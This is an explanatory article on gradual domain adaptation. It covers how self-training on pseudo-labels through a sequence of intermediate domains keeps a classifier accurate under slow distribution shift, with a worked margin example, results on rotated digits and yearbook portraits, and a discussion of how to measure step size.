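# Gradual domain shift and self-training through intermediate domains

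## Distribution shift, pseudo-labels and the gradual setting

Gradual domain adaptation is a group of machine-learning methods for keeping a classifier accurate as its inputs drift away from its training data. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed set. It is trained on examples whose labels are already known, and it stays accurate only while new inputs resemble those examples. Often the resemblance fades, a problem known as distribution shift. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, list sensors whose readings change as the hardware ages, self-driving cars that meet new road conditions, and brain-machine interfaces whose neural signals change within a day. Fresh labels would solve the problem, but few operators can afford to collect them repeatedly. Researchers therefore study how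 well a classifier can adapt using only unlabelled inputs, which arrive with ordinary use and cost almost nothing.

A collection of American school portraits has become a standard test for gradual domain shift. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) gathered 949 scanned high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013 and kept the 37,921 portraits in which the student faces the camera. They aligned the faces, converted the images to greyscale, and sorted them into male and female with an automatic classifier, passing the difficult cases to paid online workers. The format of a yearbook portrait barely changes over the century, but hairstyles, glasses and expressions do. Smiles grow much broader between the 1900s and the 1950s, and women smile more than men throughout. A classifier fitted to the early portraits might therefore treat a smile as evidence that the sitter is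 a woman, which would work tolerably in 1920 but become less reliable as men smiled more. This example is hypothetical, but any cue that tracks fashion could fail in the same way.

Each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. A classifier with two labels computes a score for each point and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and a point's margin is its distance from that boundary. For a linear classifier, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is a flat surface and the margin of a point $x$ is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. A point with a margin of 3 can move any distance less than 3, in any direction, and keep its label.

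In this literature, a domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, which gives how often each combination of input and label occurs. Kumar and colleagues work with a sequence of domains, $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$. The first is the source, where the learner has labelled examples, and the last is the target, where the classifier will be used. The domains in between are called intermediate. The learner gets only unlabelled inputs from the intermediate domains and the target. The setting is gradual if each domain is close to the one before it, by some chosen measure of distance. For the yearbooks, Kumar and colleagues used the first 2,000 portraits (1905 to 1935) as the source, the next 14,000 (up to 1969) as the intermediate data and the following 2,000 (1969 to 1973) as the target. The later portraits also have labels, but the researchers used them only to count mistakes.

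### Self-training and its alternatives

Self-training is a loop of prediction and refitting. The current model scores every unlabelled input. The procedure then hardens each score into a definite label, so that a portrait rated 60% likely to show a woman simply counts as a woman. This is a pseudo-label, a label that a model assigned and that the next step treats as if it were true. Finally the procedure fits a new model to the pseudo-labelled data. If $M_\theta$ is the current model's score and $\ell$ is a loss that penalises disagreement with a label, the new model is

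$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x_i \in S} \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x_i), \operatorname{sign}(M_\theta(x_i))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of unlabelled inputs. No human judgement enters at any point after the source.

Retraining a model on its own pseudo-labels need not change it, because it already agrees with them perfectly. The older method avoids this problem by selecting which data to label. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, explains that each round pseudo-labels only a confident portion of the data, because labelling everything in the first round would return a classifier that performs just like the original. Kumar and colleagues label nearly everything, dropping only the least confident tenth in their main experiments. They instead restrict the new model in a way that favours boundaries far from the data, so when the data have moved a little, the refitted boundary moves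 too.

Someone holding a labelled source and a pile of dated, unlabelled portraits has four options, which Kumar and colleagues compared:

| Option | Unlabelled portraits used | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | Apply the source model to the target as it stands |
| Direct self-training | The 2,000 from the target | Repeat self-training on the target alone |
| Pooled self-training | All 16,000 | Mix intermediate and target portraits, then repeat self-training on the mixture |
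| Gradual self-training | All 16,000 | Self-train on one group after another in date order, and last on the target |

Pooled self-training is a control. It uses the same photographs as gradual self-training but ignores their order, so a gap between the two points to the value of the order rather than the amount of data. Direct self-training sees far fewer pictures, so its comparison with the gradual method also reflects the amount of data. On two synthetic datasets, Kumar and colleagues corrected for this by giving the direct method as many target examples as the gradual one saw in total, but they couldn't do the same for the portraits because the number of yearbook photographs from 1970 is fixed. On the portraits, gradual self-training reached 84% accuracy, against 79% for the pooled version, 77% for the direct one and 75% for no adaptation.

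Entropy minimization is closely related to pseudo-labelling but doesn't assign explicit labels. It updates a model on unlabelled inputs to lower the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ over the classes $c$, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, usually without reusing the source data. *Tent* (2020) did this by entropy minimization, and the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists pseudo-labelling as another widely used method.

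### Neighbouring problems

Most work on adapting without target labels uses no intermediate domains. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe this standard setting, unsupervised domain adaptation, as a single step from a labelled source to an unlabelled target, and note that its methods degrade badly when the two are far apart. One classic approach reweights the source examples so that the mixture looks like the target, which requires the two domains to overlap. If no portrait from 1920 resembles one from 1972, there are no source examples to give more weight to. Kumar and colleagues add that even where the domains do overlap, the weights often grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Intermediate domains offer a way around this because neighbours in the sequence can be close even when the source and target have nothing in common.

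An older line of theory does deal with slow change, but it assumes labels all the way along. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, studied a learner that receives examples while their distribution moves slowly and continually. His upper bound on the error falls at first as examples accumulate and then settles at a level that depends on how fast the distribution moves. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, make the reason easy to see. Let the learner refit on its latest $m$ labelled examples. Up to constants, its error exceeds the best achievable by at most

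$$\sqrt{d/m} + m\Delta,$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is and $\Delta$ is the most by which any classifier's loss can change in one step. A longer window reduces the first term, which comes from having a finite sample, and increases the second, which comes from using stale examples. The best window has a length of about $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ and leaves an excess error of about $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. The number of steps since the start does not appear in that expression. A learner with fresh labels can drift for a century and be no worse off than after a decade, because new labels keep correcting old mistakes. Pseudo-labels offer no such correction.

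Labels can also reveal concept drift, a change in the correct label for a given input, when inputs alone may not. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the images stay the same while their correct interpretation changes, and points out that the stream of images may then give no sign of the change. Self-training cannot help in that case. The gradual setting allows the best classifier to change between steps, but the inputs must also shift, and slowly enough that the previous model labels most of them correctly.

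### From traffic cameras to a theory

Research on gradual change without labels began in computer vision, and at first it did not use pseudo-labels. Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014), in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, studied test data that keep evolving instead of forming one fixed target. Online learning did not suit this problem because it requires the correct answer after each prediction. In one test, they labelled 50 consecutive frames from a fixed traffic camera, covering two and a half hours, by whether cars were at or approaching the intersection. They then classified the frames of the next five days through darkness, fog and snow. In another, they classified vehicles built up to 2000 as sedans or trucks, with labels only for models from 1950 to 1954. Their method summarises recent inputs by a low-dimensional subspace, lets that subspace change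 slowly, and keeps realigning the labelled data with it. Over the five days of traffic, it raised average precision, a score out of 100, from 80.4 to 84.3 with their better classifier. On the vehicles, with the strongest image features, one type of classifier improved by almost four points and the other got worse.

Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments*, applied the idea to a deep network that marks the drivable part of a road image. They had labels for morning images only, and adapted through midday, afternoon and evening to night. At each stage, a second network is trained to distinguish source images from current-domain images using the first network's internal features, while the first network is trained to make those features hard to tell apart. At night the unadapted model scored 76.3, adaptation in one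 step 78.7, adaptation to all the domains pooled 78.8, and incremental adaptation 80.2. These differences are small and reported without error bars, and the sequence was not really smooth, because the street lights came on before the last stage. In a cleaner test on handwritten digits, gradually squashed to 0.3 of their height, accuracy rose with the number of intermediate domains up to somewhere between 10 and 20 and then levelled off.

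The closest forerunner of gradual self-training came from pathology. *Gradual domain adaptation for segmenting whole slide images showing pathological variability* (Gadermayr, Eschweiler and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for outlining structures in kidney tissue at successive stages of disease. The researchers knew roughly how far the disease had progressed in each slide. They started with a network trained on healthy tissue and moved through the stages in order, using the network's own outlines as training labels for each one. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they kept the hand-labelled healthy slides in the training data throughout, as an anchor.

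A model that adapts to new domains can forget earlier ones. Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) found this in *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains* when they adapted a digit classifier from upright digits through successive 45-degree rotations. The final model scored 96.0% on the last rotation and 51.6% on upright digits. When they also trained the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on a few stored examples, it scored 90.4% on upright digits and did no worse on the last rotation. Continual learning requires a model to retain what it learned earlier, whereas gradual domain adaptation counts errors only on the target or, in a running stream, on the current domain. A classifier adapted to portraits from 1973 can therefore forget those from 1920 without affecting its measured accuracy. Forgetting matters for a car's vision system, which must work in daylight again after adapting to night.

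*AdaGraph* (2019) used the yearbook portraits to test a model that updates itself on incoming images, but there was still no theory of when such methods should work. Kumar and colleagues offered what was, to their knowledge, the first theory of gradual domain adaptation. They started from a problem that the experiments had overlooked. A small shift is easier to handle than a large one, but each step can add error, and in self-training the model from one step labels the data for the next. Suppose each of twenty steps spoils 1% of the labels that were still right. About 18% are wrong by the end, which is worse than a single jump that spoils 15%. The total is higher still if a model fitted to slightly wrong labels makes more mistakes than those labels contained. But each additional domain also provides more unlabelled data, as He and colleagues observe, so intuition alone does not settle whether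 many small steps lead to more total error than one large one.

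## Why small steps can succeed where one jump fails

In some cases small steps add no error, while a single jump over the same distance leaves a classifier wrong on every example. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a case small enough to check by hand, with two classes, one point in each class, and three domains.

### A worked example

Each input has two coordinates. In the source domain, half of the examples are at (1, 1) with label +1, and the other half are at (−1, −1) with label −1. The positive point moves to (1, 1/3) in the intermediate domain and to (1, −1/3) in the target domain. The negative point moves to (−1, −1/3) and then to (−1, 1/3). The classifier is linear, with score $w \cdot x + b$ and a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1.

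Training minimises the ramp loss. Let $m$ be the score multiplied by the label, so that $m$ is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. The loss is

$$r(m) = \min\big(1, \max(0, 1 - m)\big).$$

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct prediction with $m \ge 1$, and between 0 and 1 for a correct prediction with a smaller $m$. Because $w$ has length at most 1, the score can change by at most 1 over a distance of 1. A point with a score of 1 is therefore at least 1 away from the decision boundary, so zero loss means every example has a margin of at least 1.

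The source classifier has $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so its score is the second coordinate. It scores the positive source point at 1 and the negative one at −1, which gives zero loss. Each step of the drift moves each point by 2/3, which is less than the margin, but the two steps together move it by 4/3, which exceeds the margin. The table gives the positive point's score under this classifier and two others. The negative point's score is always the negative of that number.

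| Domain | Positive point | Score under (0, 1) | Score under (1, 0) | Score under (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | −1/3 | 1 | 0.6 |

Direct self-training starts by applying (0, 1) to the target. The positive point scores −1/3 and gets the pseudo-label −1, while the negative point gets +1, so both labels are wrong. Refitting on these labels gives, for example, $w = (-1, 0)$, which scores the positive point at −1 and the negative point at 1, with zero loss. Any other classifier with zero loss on those labels must also give the positive point a score of −1 or lower, so it is just as wrong. Further rounds reproduce the same pseudo-labels. The error stays at 100%, but an operator can't detect this from the training loss, which is zero.

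Gradual self-training first applies the classifier (0, 1) to the intermediate domain. The positive point scores 1/3, which has the right sign, so both pseudo-labels are correct. But a score of 1/3 gives a loss of 2/3, so the old classifier is no longer good enough. To reach zero loss, a new classifier must satisfy $w_1 + w_2/3 \ge 1 + |b|$. Given the limit on the length of $w$, only a narrow range of classifiers qualifies. With $b = 0$, the range runs from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), and $|b|$ is at most about 0.05. Every classifier in this range gives the target's positive point a score above 0.5, so it labels the whole target correctly. A final refit on those labels brings the scores back to 1.

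The classifier (1, 0) also has zero loss on the source and stays correct throughout without any adaptation, but nothing in the source data favours it over (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues note that choosing the classifier with the widest margin does not solve the problem in general. Here, that classifier points along the diagonal. It classifies all three domains above correctly, with a score of 0.47 on the target's positive point. If the drift continues for two more steps of 2/3, the positive point reaches (1, −5/3) and the diagonal classifier misclassifies it with a score of −0.47. Gradual self-training still follows the drift, because (1, 0) still separates the classes with a margin of 1.

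### The argument in general

The same reasoning works for any number of points. It needs five premises, where $\gamma$ is the margin that training enforces:

1. *Starting margin.* The source model classifies every source example correctly, at a distance of at least $\gamma$ from its boundary.
2. *Short steps.* Each class can get from its position in one domain to its position in the next without any point moving as far as $\gamma$.
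3. *Separability.* In every domain, some classifier in the allowed family separates the classes with margin $\gamma$. It need not be the same classifier each time.
4. *Fixed proportions.* The share of each class stays constant.
5. *A refit that restores the margin.* Training on correctly labelled data produces a classifier with margin $\gamma$ again.

If the weight vector has a length of at most $R$, then the margin is $\gamma = 1/R$. Moving a point by a distance $\rho$ changes its score by at most $R\rho$. A point in the old domain has a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so if $\rho$ is less than $1/R$, the score keeps its sign. Every pseudo-label in the new domain is therefore correct, and refitting on these labels amounts to ordinary supervised learning, although nobody has labelled the new data. By the separability and refitting premises, the new classifier has the full margin,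 so the same argument applies to the next step. Kumar and colleagues compare the margin to a buffer that each step reduces and each refit restores.

Many steps need not add up to a large error, because under these premises no step introduces wrong labels. Only the length of the longest step matters, not the total distance from source to target. This conclusion assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a perfect starting classifier, and without those the errors can grow from step to step. The premises are also stricter than necessary, because a class that moves parallel to the boundary can travel any distance without any label changing, as the classifier (1, 0) shows.

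Each premise rules out a different cause of failure. The first is too small a starting margin. If the labelled data in the example sat at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), the same classifier (0, 1) would label every source example correctly, but with a margin of only 1/3, so the first step of 2/3 would flip both predictions. High accuracy on the source therefore doesn't guarantee that self-training will work for even one step. Steps that are too long cause the same failure, and removing the intermediate domain turns two steps of 2/3 into one of 4/3.

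Without separability, the classes can meet and exchange places. For example, if the inputs have a single coordinate, the positives might drift from 1 to −1 while the negatives drift from −1 to 1. The two clusters meet at zero and move apart again, and a model that still labels the right-hand cluster positive is now wrong about both. If the clusters had instead met and turned back, the unlabelled inputs would look identical, but the same model would be right about both. Kumar and colleagues point out that without some lower bound on separation, no one could tell a complete exchange of the classes from no change at all. Their idealised analysis, with two Gaussian classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, therefore requires the distance from zero to each centre to stay at least four times as large as any single step.

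The premise of fixed class proportions matters less than the others when the classifier is perfect, because if no example can cross the boundary, the number of examples in each class makes no difference. It matters more once the model makes mistakes. If a model gets 10% of a rare class wrong, those mistakes affect 0.5% of all examples when the class is 5% of the data, but 5% when the class grows to 50%. The premise also matters if a class temporarily disappears. In a domain with only positive examples, every pseudo-label is +1, so a classifier that always predicts +1 has zero loss but retains no information about where the negatives were when they return.

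Finally, the refit has to restore the margin as well as agree with the pseudo-labels. If the limit on the length of $w$ is lifted, (0, 3) also has zero loss on the intermediate domain, because it scores the positive point at 3 × 1/3 = 1. It makes the same predictions as (0, 1), so the boundary hasn't moved and the next step flips every label.

### Why target data alone cannot name the classes

In this example, a different method could succeed in one jump, without intermediate data, by giving each target cluster the label of the nearest source cluster. The positive source point (1, 1) is 1.33 away from the target's positive point and 2.11 away from the negative one, so this rule gets both labels right. Self-training fails here because it uses the old boundary to assign labels, but the example does not yet prove that every method must fail in one jump.

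After one more step of drift, this solution no longer works. The positive point is at (1, −1) and the negative one at (−1, 1), each 2 away from both source points. In a second history with the same source, the positive point moves sideways instead of down, from (1, 1) to (1/3, 1), then (−1/3, 1) and finally (−1, 1), and the negative point mirrors it. Both histories have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, with half the examples at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1), but the correct target labels are opposite. A method that uses only the source and the target must give the same answer in both cases, so whatever it gets right in one history it gets wrong in the other. The intermediate domains remove the ambiguity. The first one has points at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3) in the first history and at (1/3, 1) and (−1/3, −1) in the second, and in each case a point inherits the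 right label from its predecessor, which is only 2/3 away.

Research on learning from labelled and unlabelled data separates the task of dividing inputs into regions from the task of matching those regions to classes. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) uses the unlabelled data to divide the input space into as many regions as there are classes. The unlabelled data cannot show which class belongs to which region, so a few labelled examples have to determine the assignment. There are two possible assignments for two classes and 3,628,800 for ten.

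The labels needed for this second task are few but very valuable. *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* (2007) reports a 1995 result of Castelli and Cover that labelled examples are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones in classification. Dan and colleagues find that the number of labels needed grows roughly as $K \log K$ for $K$ classes, the same rate as the number of random cards a collector must buy to complete a set of $K$. For ten equally common digits whose regions are already known, it takes about 29 random draws on average to get at least one label for every region. An operator who can get 29 labels from the target may not need intermediate domains, so gradual self-training is for cases where even that many labels are unavailable.

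Self-training objectives have the same ambiguity. Kumar and colleagues describe self-training as reducing the average of $\phi(|w \cdot x|)$ over unlabelled inputs, where $\phi$ is a decreasing function. The absolute value discards the sign, so $w$ and $-w$ always have the same loss although they give opposite labels. The starting point of the search determines which one it finds. In their Gaussian analysis, Kumar and colleagues therefore require each new weight vector to be within distance 1/2 of the previous one. The previous classifier then determines which label each class gets, and small shifts between domains ensure that the correct solution is the nearby one.

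One of the labelling rules Dan and colleagues analyse is a majority vote, in which each region takes the label that most of its labelled examples have. Pseudo-labels can work in a similar way. If the old model labels most of each cluster correctly, and the refit places its boundary in the gap between clusters, the refit corrects the minority of wrong pseudo-labels. If the old model is wrong about most of a cluster, the refit spreads the mistake to the rest of it. This guarantee is only partial, because mislabelled examples can also move the boundary out of the gap.

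The argument assumes that classes and clusters coincide. Dan and colleagues warn that the true labels may not match the boundaries of dense regions. When one class forms several clusters, or two classes share one, following the clusters is not the same as following the classes.

The old boundary can also fail in trained networks. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) studies graph neural networks, which classify items using their links to other items as well as their features. On a synthetic dataset, the source and target examples hardly overlapped in the network's internal representation. The source model classified every source example correctly, but its boundary did not work on the target, and direct adaptation failed. Adapting through a series of intermediate graphs worked better than direct adaptation across several network types, adaptation methods and datasets.

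### The test of 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested the claim on three datasets, one artificial, one partly artificial and one real. On each, they compared the four options described earlier, from no adaptation to gradual self-training.

In the Gaussian dataset, each of two classes moves in a straight line between a starting and a finishing position, both drawn at random in a space of 100 dimensions. The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. It was trained on 500 labelled examples from the starting position and 500 unlabelled examples from each of ten intermediate domains, then tested on 1,000 further examples from the finishing position.

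The digit experiment used 50,000 handwritten numerals from the MNIST collection, with 5,000 for training the source model, 1,000 for checking it, 42,000 as intermediate images and 2,000 as target images. The source images were rotated by up to 5 degrees, the intermediate images by an angle that rose steadily from 5 to 60 degrees, and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not follow a particular numeral as it turned. Gradual self-training took the intermediate images in groups of 2,000, giving 21 steps of about 2.6 degrees each.

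Kumar and colleagues split the portraits by date, as described earlier. They used half of the 2,000 source photographs for training and half for checking, and the images were 32 pixels square. For both the digits and the portraits, they trained a small network with three convolutional layers, which reached 97% to 98% accuracy on held-out source images. At each step they dropped the tenth of the images on which the model was least confident. They gave the direct and pooled methods as many rounds of self-training as the gradual one, and chose the length of training without using intermediate or target data. The figures are average accuracies over five runs, with 90% confidence intervals.

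| Method | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.6 |
| Direct self-training | 49.6 ± 0.0 | 33.0 ± 2.2 | 76.9 ± 2.1 |
| Pooled self-training | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 38.0 ± 1.6 | 78.9 ± 3.0 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |

The digits come closest to the worked example. Direct self-training gained about one point over the unadapted source model, even with as many target images as the gradual method saw along the whole path, while gradual self-training gained 56 points. The source model got two thirds of the target images wrong, so for most digits the most common predicted label in each cluster was probably wrong before the first refit. Pooling the images helped only a little, so their order mattered far more than their number here.

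On the Gaussian data, direct self-training did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 49.6%. This accuracy did not vary between runs, as one would expect from a model that puts nearly every target example into the same class. But pooling reached 92.5% because of how the data were constructed. Random directions in 100 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so each class starts and finishes about 10 units from the origin, in unrelated directions. The source classifier uses only the starting directions. As a class moves, its score shrinks in proportion to the distance left to travel, so it stays on the correct side of the decision boundary until close to the end. Most of the pool therefore gets correct pseudo-labels in the first round.

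The Gaussian classes are also easy to separate. Their paths stay at least about 10 units apart, while each class has a spread of only 0.2 to 0.3 in any one direction. A single flat boundary can separate the two entire paths, and repeated rounds of self-training on the pooled data can move the classifier towards it without any information about order. The rotated digits are not so easy to separate. The source model mislabels a large part of the pool, and a convolutional network is flexible enough to learn many of those wrong labels. The Gaussian result is therefore good evidence that intermediate data help, but much weaker evidence that their order does.

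### Why the gain on the portraits is small

The portraits are the only one of the three datasets whose shift nobody designed. The gradual method beat pooling on them by 4.9 points and direct self-training by 6.9. One reason the margins were not larger is that there was less to gain. The source model still classified three quarters of the target portraits correctly, so the drift had not reversed the classes, and direct self-training could start from mostly correct pseudo-labels.

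Limited room is only part of the explanation. Accuracy fell from 98% on source portraits to 75.3% on the target, and gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of that loss. It recovered about 85% of the loss on the digits and nearly all of it on the Gaussian data. (These shares assume that the best achievable accuracy on the target equals accuracy on the source, which may be too optimistic for the portraits.) The premises also fit the portraits less well. Kumar and colleagues show that the proportion of women in the photographs changes over the years, and suggest that this may make the task harder for self-training. Nobody controls how much faces, hair and clothing change between one group of 2,000 photographs and the next, and photographs of men and women may not form two separate clusters.

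Kumar and colleagues repeated the portrait test with several changes to the procedure:

| Setting | No adaptation | Direct | Pooled | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 75.3 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| No images discarded | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| Groups of 1,000 instead of 2,000 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| Training 50% longer | 77.3 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| 20,000 intermediate images, later target | not reported | 56.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 |

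Gradual self-training came first every time, so the result is unlikely to depend on one lucky setting. The size of its lead is less stable, since the direct method narrowed the gap to 3.2 points with longer training. Part of the lead in the main test may therefore reflect how long the models trained.

In the last row, extending the path by 6,000 photographs lowered the accuracy of gradual self-training from 84% to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. Either some step along the way was too large for the model's margin, or small errors accumulated, or some visual cue came to indicate the opposite class. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which. Using the photographs in order still gave accuracy about three points higher than pooling them, but the classifier was not usable.

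### Later comparisons

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SWAT*, report a similar comparison as a baseline for their own method. They list the accuracy of gradual self-training with two to six domains, where two means only the source and the target, which is direct self-training. Two of their four datasets are new to the comparison. One contains digit images whose brightness range shifts from 0–1 to 1–2. The other is a table of forest measurements, sorted by distance to water, in which the task is to tell two kinds of tree apart.

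| Domains available | Digits rotated to 45° | Brightened digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.9 | 27.0 | 75.0 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 34.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 55.0 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 73.1 |

As in the 2020 results, intermediate domains helped a great deal when the researchers created the shift and much less when they did not. On the portraits, adding the first intermediate domain made no difference, and accuracy passed 80% only with the fourth. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of shorter steps, because each added domain also brings more unlabelled data, and Wang and colleagues did not include a pooled control.

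Other recent figures that look like replications probably aren't. The summary table in *SWAT* lists 83.8% on rotated digits and 82.6% on portraits for gradual self-training. The same numbers appear in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Zixi Wang is an author of all three papers, and both figures match, to the decimal, those from a separate test that Kumar and colleagues ran in 2020. That test rotated digits to 60 degrees, whereas the two 2025 papers rotate them only to 45, so the later papers most likely copied the numbers. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) keeps the 2020 division of the portraits but doesn't use the 14,000 intermediate photographs, so its results don't show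 whether those photographs help.

The dynamic-weighting paper offers new evidence from its own method, a form of self-training that shifts its emphasis from one domain to the next in small increments. On the rotated digits, the method reached 81.5% with only the source and target and no such increments. One intermediate domain raised that to 95.9%, and three more added only one point. On the portraits, it reached 83.7% with the source and target alone, about the same as gradual self-training achieved in 2020 with all 14,000 intermediate photographs. Four intermediate domains raised it to 85.3%.

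## What counts as a small step that keeps the classes apart

Gradual self-training works when each step is small and the classes stay apart. Researchers have defined both conditions in several ways, and the same change can be small by one measure of distance and large by another.

### Measuring a step

A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability goes from each point $x$ to each point $x'$, and the $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

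$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_\gamma \int \lVert x - x'\rVert^p \, d\gamma(x,x')\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 1$ this is the average distance travelled. A higher $p$ gives more weight to long moves, and in the limit $W_\infty$ only the longest move counts.

Two other common measures don't depend on how far examples move. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is infinite if $P$ has examples where $Q$ has none.

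To compare these measures, suppose every example of a class is at zero on a line and the decision boundary is 1 away. The table gives the size of three possible changes, with KL taken from the old distribution to the new one.

| Change | Total variation | KL | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every example moves by 0.1 | 1 | infinite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One example in 1,000 moves by 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10 |
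| One example in 20 moves by 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 10 |

The old model labels everything correctly after the uniform move of 0.1, although total variation and KL are at their maximum. The single outlier's move makes $W_\infty$ ten times the margin, which violates the assumption of short steps, but at most 0.1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) raise this objection to the 2020 theory in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, noting that a few outliers can make $W_\infty$ unbounded while $W_1$ and $W_2$ remain small.

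Kumar and colleagues apply $W_\infty$ to each class separately and take the larger result:

$$\rho(P,Q) = \max_{y} W_\infty\big(P_{X|Y=y},\, Q_{X|Y=y}\big).$$

A step is small enough if $\rho$, which is measured separately for each class, is less than the margin $1/R$. Measuring the classes together can hide a shift. If two equally large classes sit at 1 and −1 and swap places in one step, the pooled inputs don't change, but each class has moved by 2. Calculating $\rho$ therefore requires labels. If class proportions are fixed, the $W_\infty$ distance between the pooled inputs is at most $\rho$, so a pooled distance of $1/R$ or more proves that a step is too large, but a smaller one doesn't prove that it is small enough.

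Wang, Li and Zhao instead measure the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels. They treat the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, so an example whose input stays the same but whose label flips has moved by 2. They show that the average loss of any fixed classifier changes between two domains by at most a constant times $W_p$, for any $p \ge 1$, provided that the classifier's score and the loss both vary smoothly. A limit on $W_p$ allows many more kinds of change than a limit on $W_\infty$, and it tolerates outliers. But the result only limits how much worse the old model gets, and one of the 2020 experiments shows that the next refit may not undo that decline.

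### Small steps that do not help

In their main rotated-digit test, Kumar and colleagues increased the angle of the images steadily from source to target. They also ran a version with the same source and target but no images at intermediate angles. The first of its twenty domains had 95% of its images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and 5% by 55 to 60 degrees, the next had 90% and 10%, and so on until all the images were at the target angle. Successive domains differ by at most 0.05 in total variation, as in the last row of the table.

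Gradual self-training reached 33.5 ± 1.5% accuracy on the target, and direct self-training reached 33.0 ± 2.2%. When the angles rose steadily, the gradual method reached 87.9%.

The first step explains the failure. The source model is right about only 32% of the images at the target angle, so it mislabels about two thirds of them. These images make up a twentieth of the first domain, so they add only about 3.4 percentage points to the error there, and the shift is small in total variation. But they differ from the source images as much as they would after a single jump, and the domain has no images at 20 or 40 degrees to link them to the upright ones. The refitted model learns the wrong labels and carries them into the next domain, which has twice as many tilted images. Total variation does limit the change in any classifier's error to 5 points per step, but over twenty steps that allows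 a change of 100 points.

Kumar and colleagues explain the result by saying that the Wasserstein distance is large, because each image turns by about 55 degrees. That is true of $W_\infty$ but not of $W_1$. Each step moves a twentieth of the images the whole way, so it covers a twentieth of the $W_1$ distance from source to target. The twenty steps add up to exactly that distance, and no path between the two domains can be shorter in $W_1$. The experiment therefore counts against using $W_1$, total variation or KL to test whether steps are small enough.

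This kind of change could easily happen in practice. If a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, the share of images from the new model rises gradually, and the average image statistics drift smoothly. But each image comes from either the old model or the new one, so none is halfway between them.

### Versions of "apart"

Kumar and colleagues' separation assumption is that in every domain, some linear classifier with a weight vector no longer than $R$ has a ramp loss of at most $\alpha^*$. An example with a score of 1/2 or less on the correct side has a loss of at least 1/2, so at most a fraction $2\alpha^*$ of the examples can be that close to the boundary or beyond it (4% if $\alpha^*$ is 0.02). Whether the assumption holds depends on the model as well as the data, because two classes with a wide but curved gap between them are separated for a neural network but may not be for a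 linear classifier.

Their Gaussian analysis instead uses the earlier condition that the distance from zero to the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ is always at least four times the size of any step. This keeps the classes distinguishable but not necessarily easy to classify. If the spread $\sigma$ of each class in every direction equals the length of $\mu$, the best possible classifier still gets 16% of the examples wrong. Gradual self-training finds that classifier, given unlimited unlabelled data and a good start.

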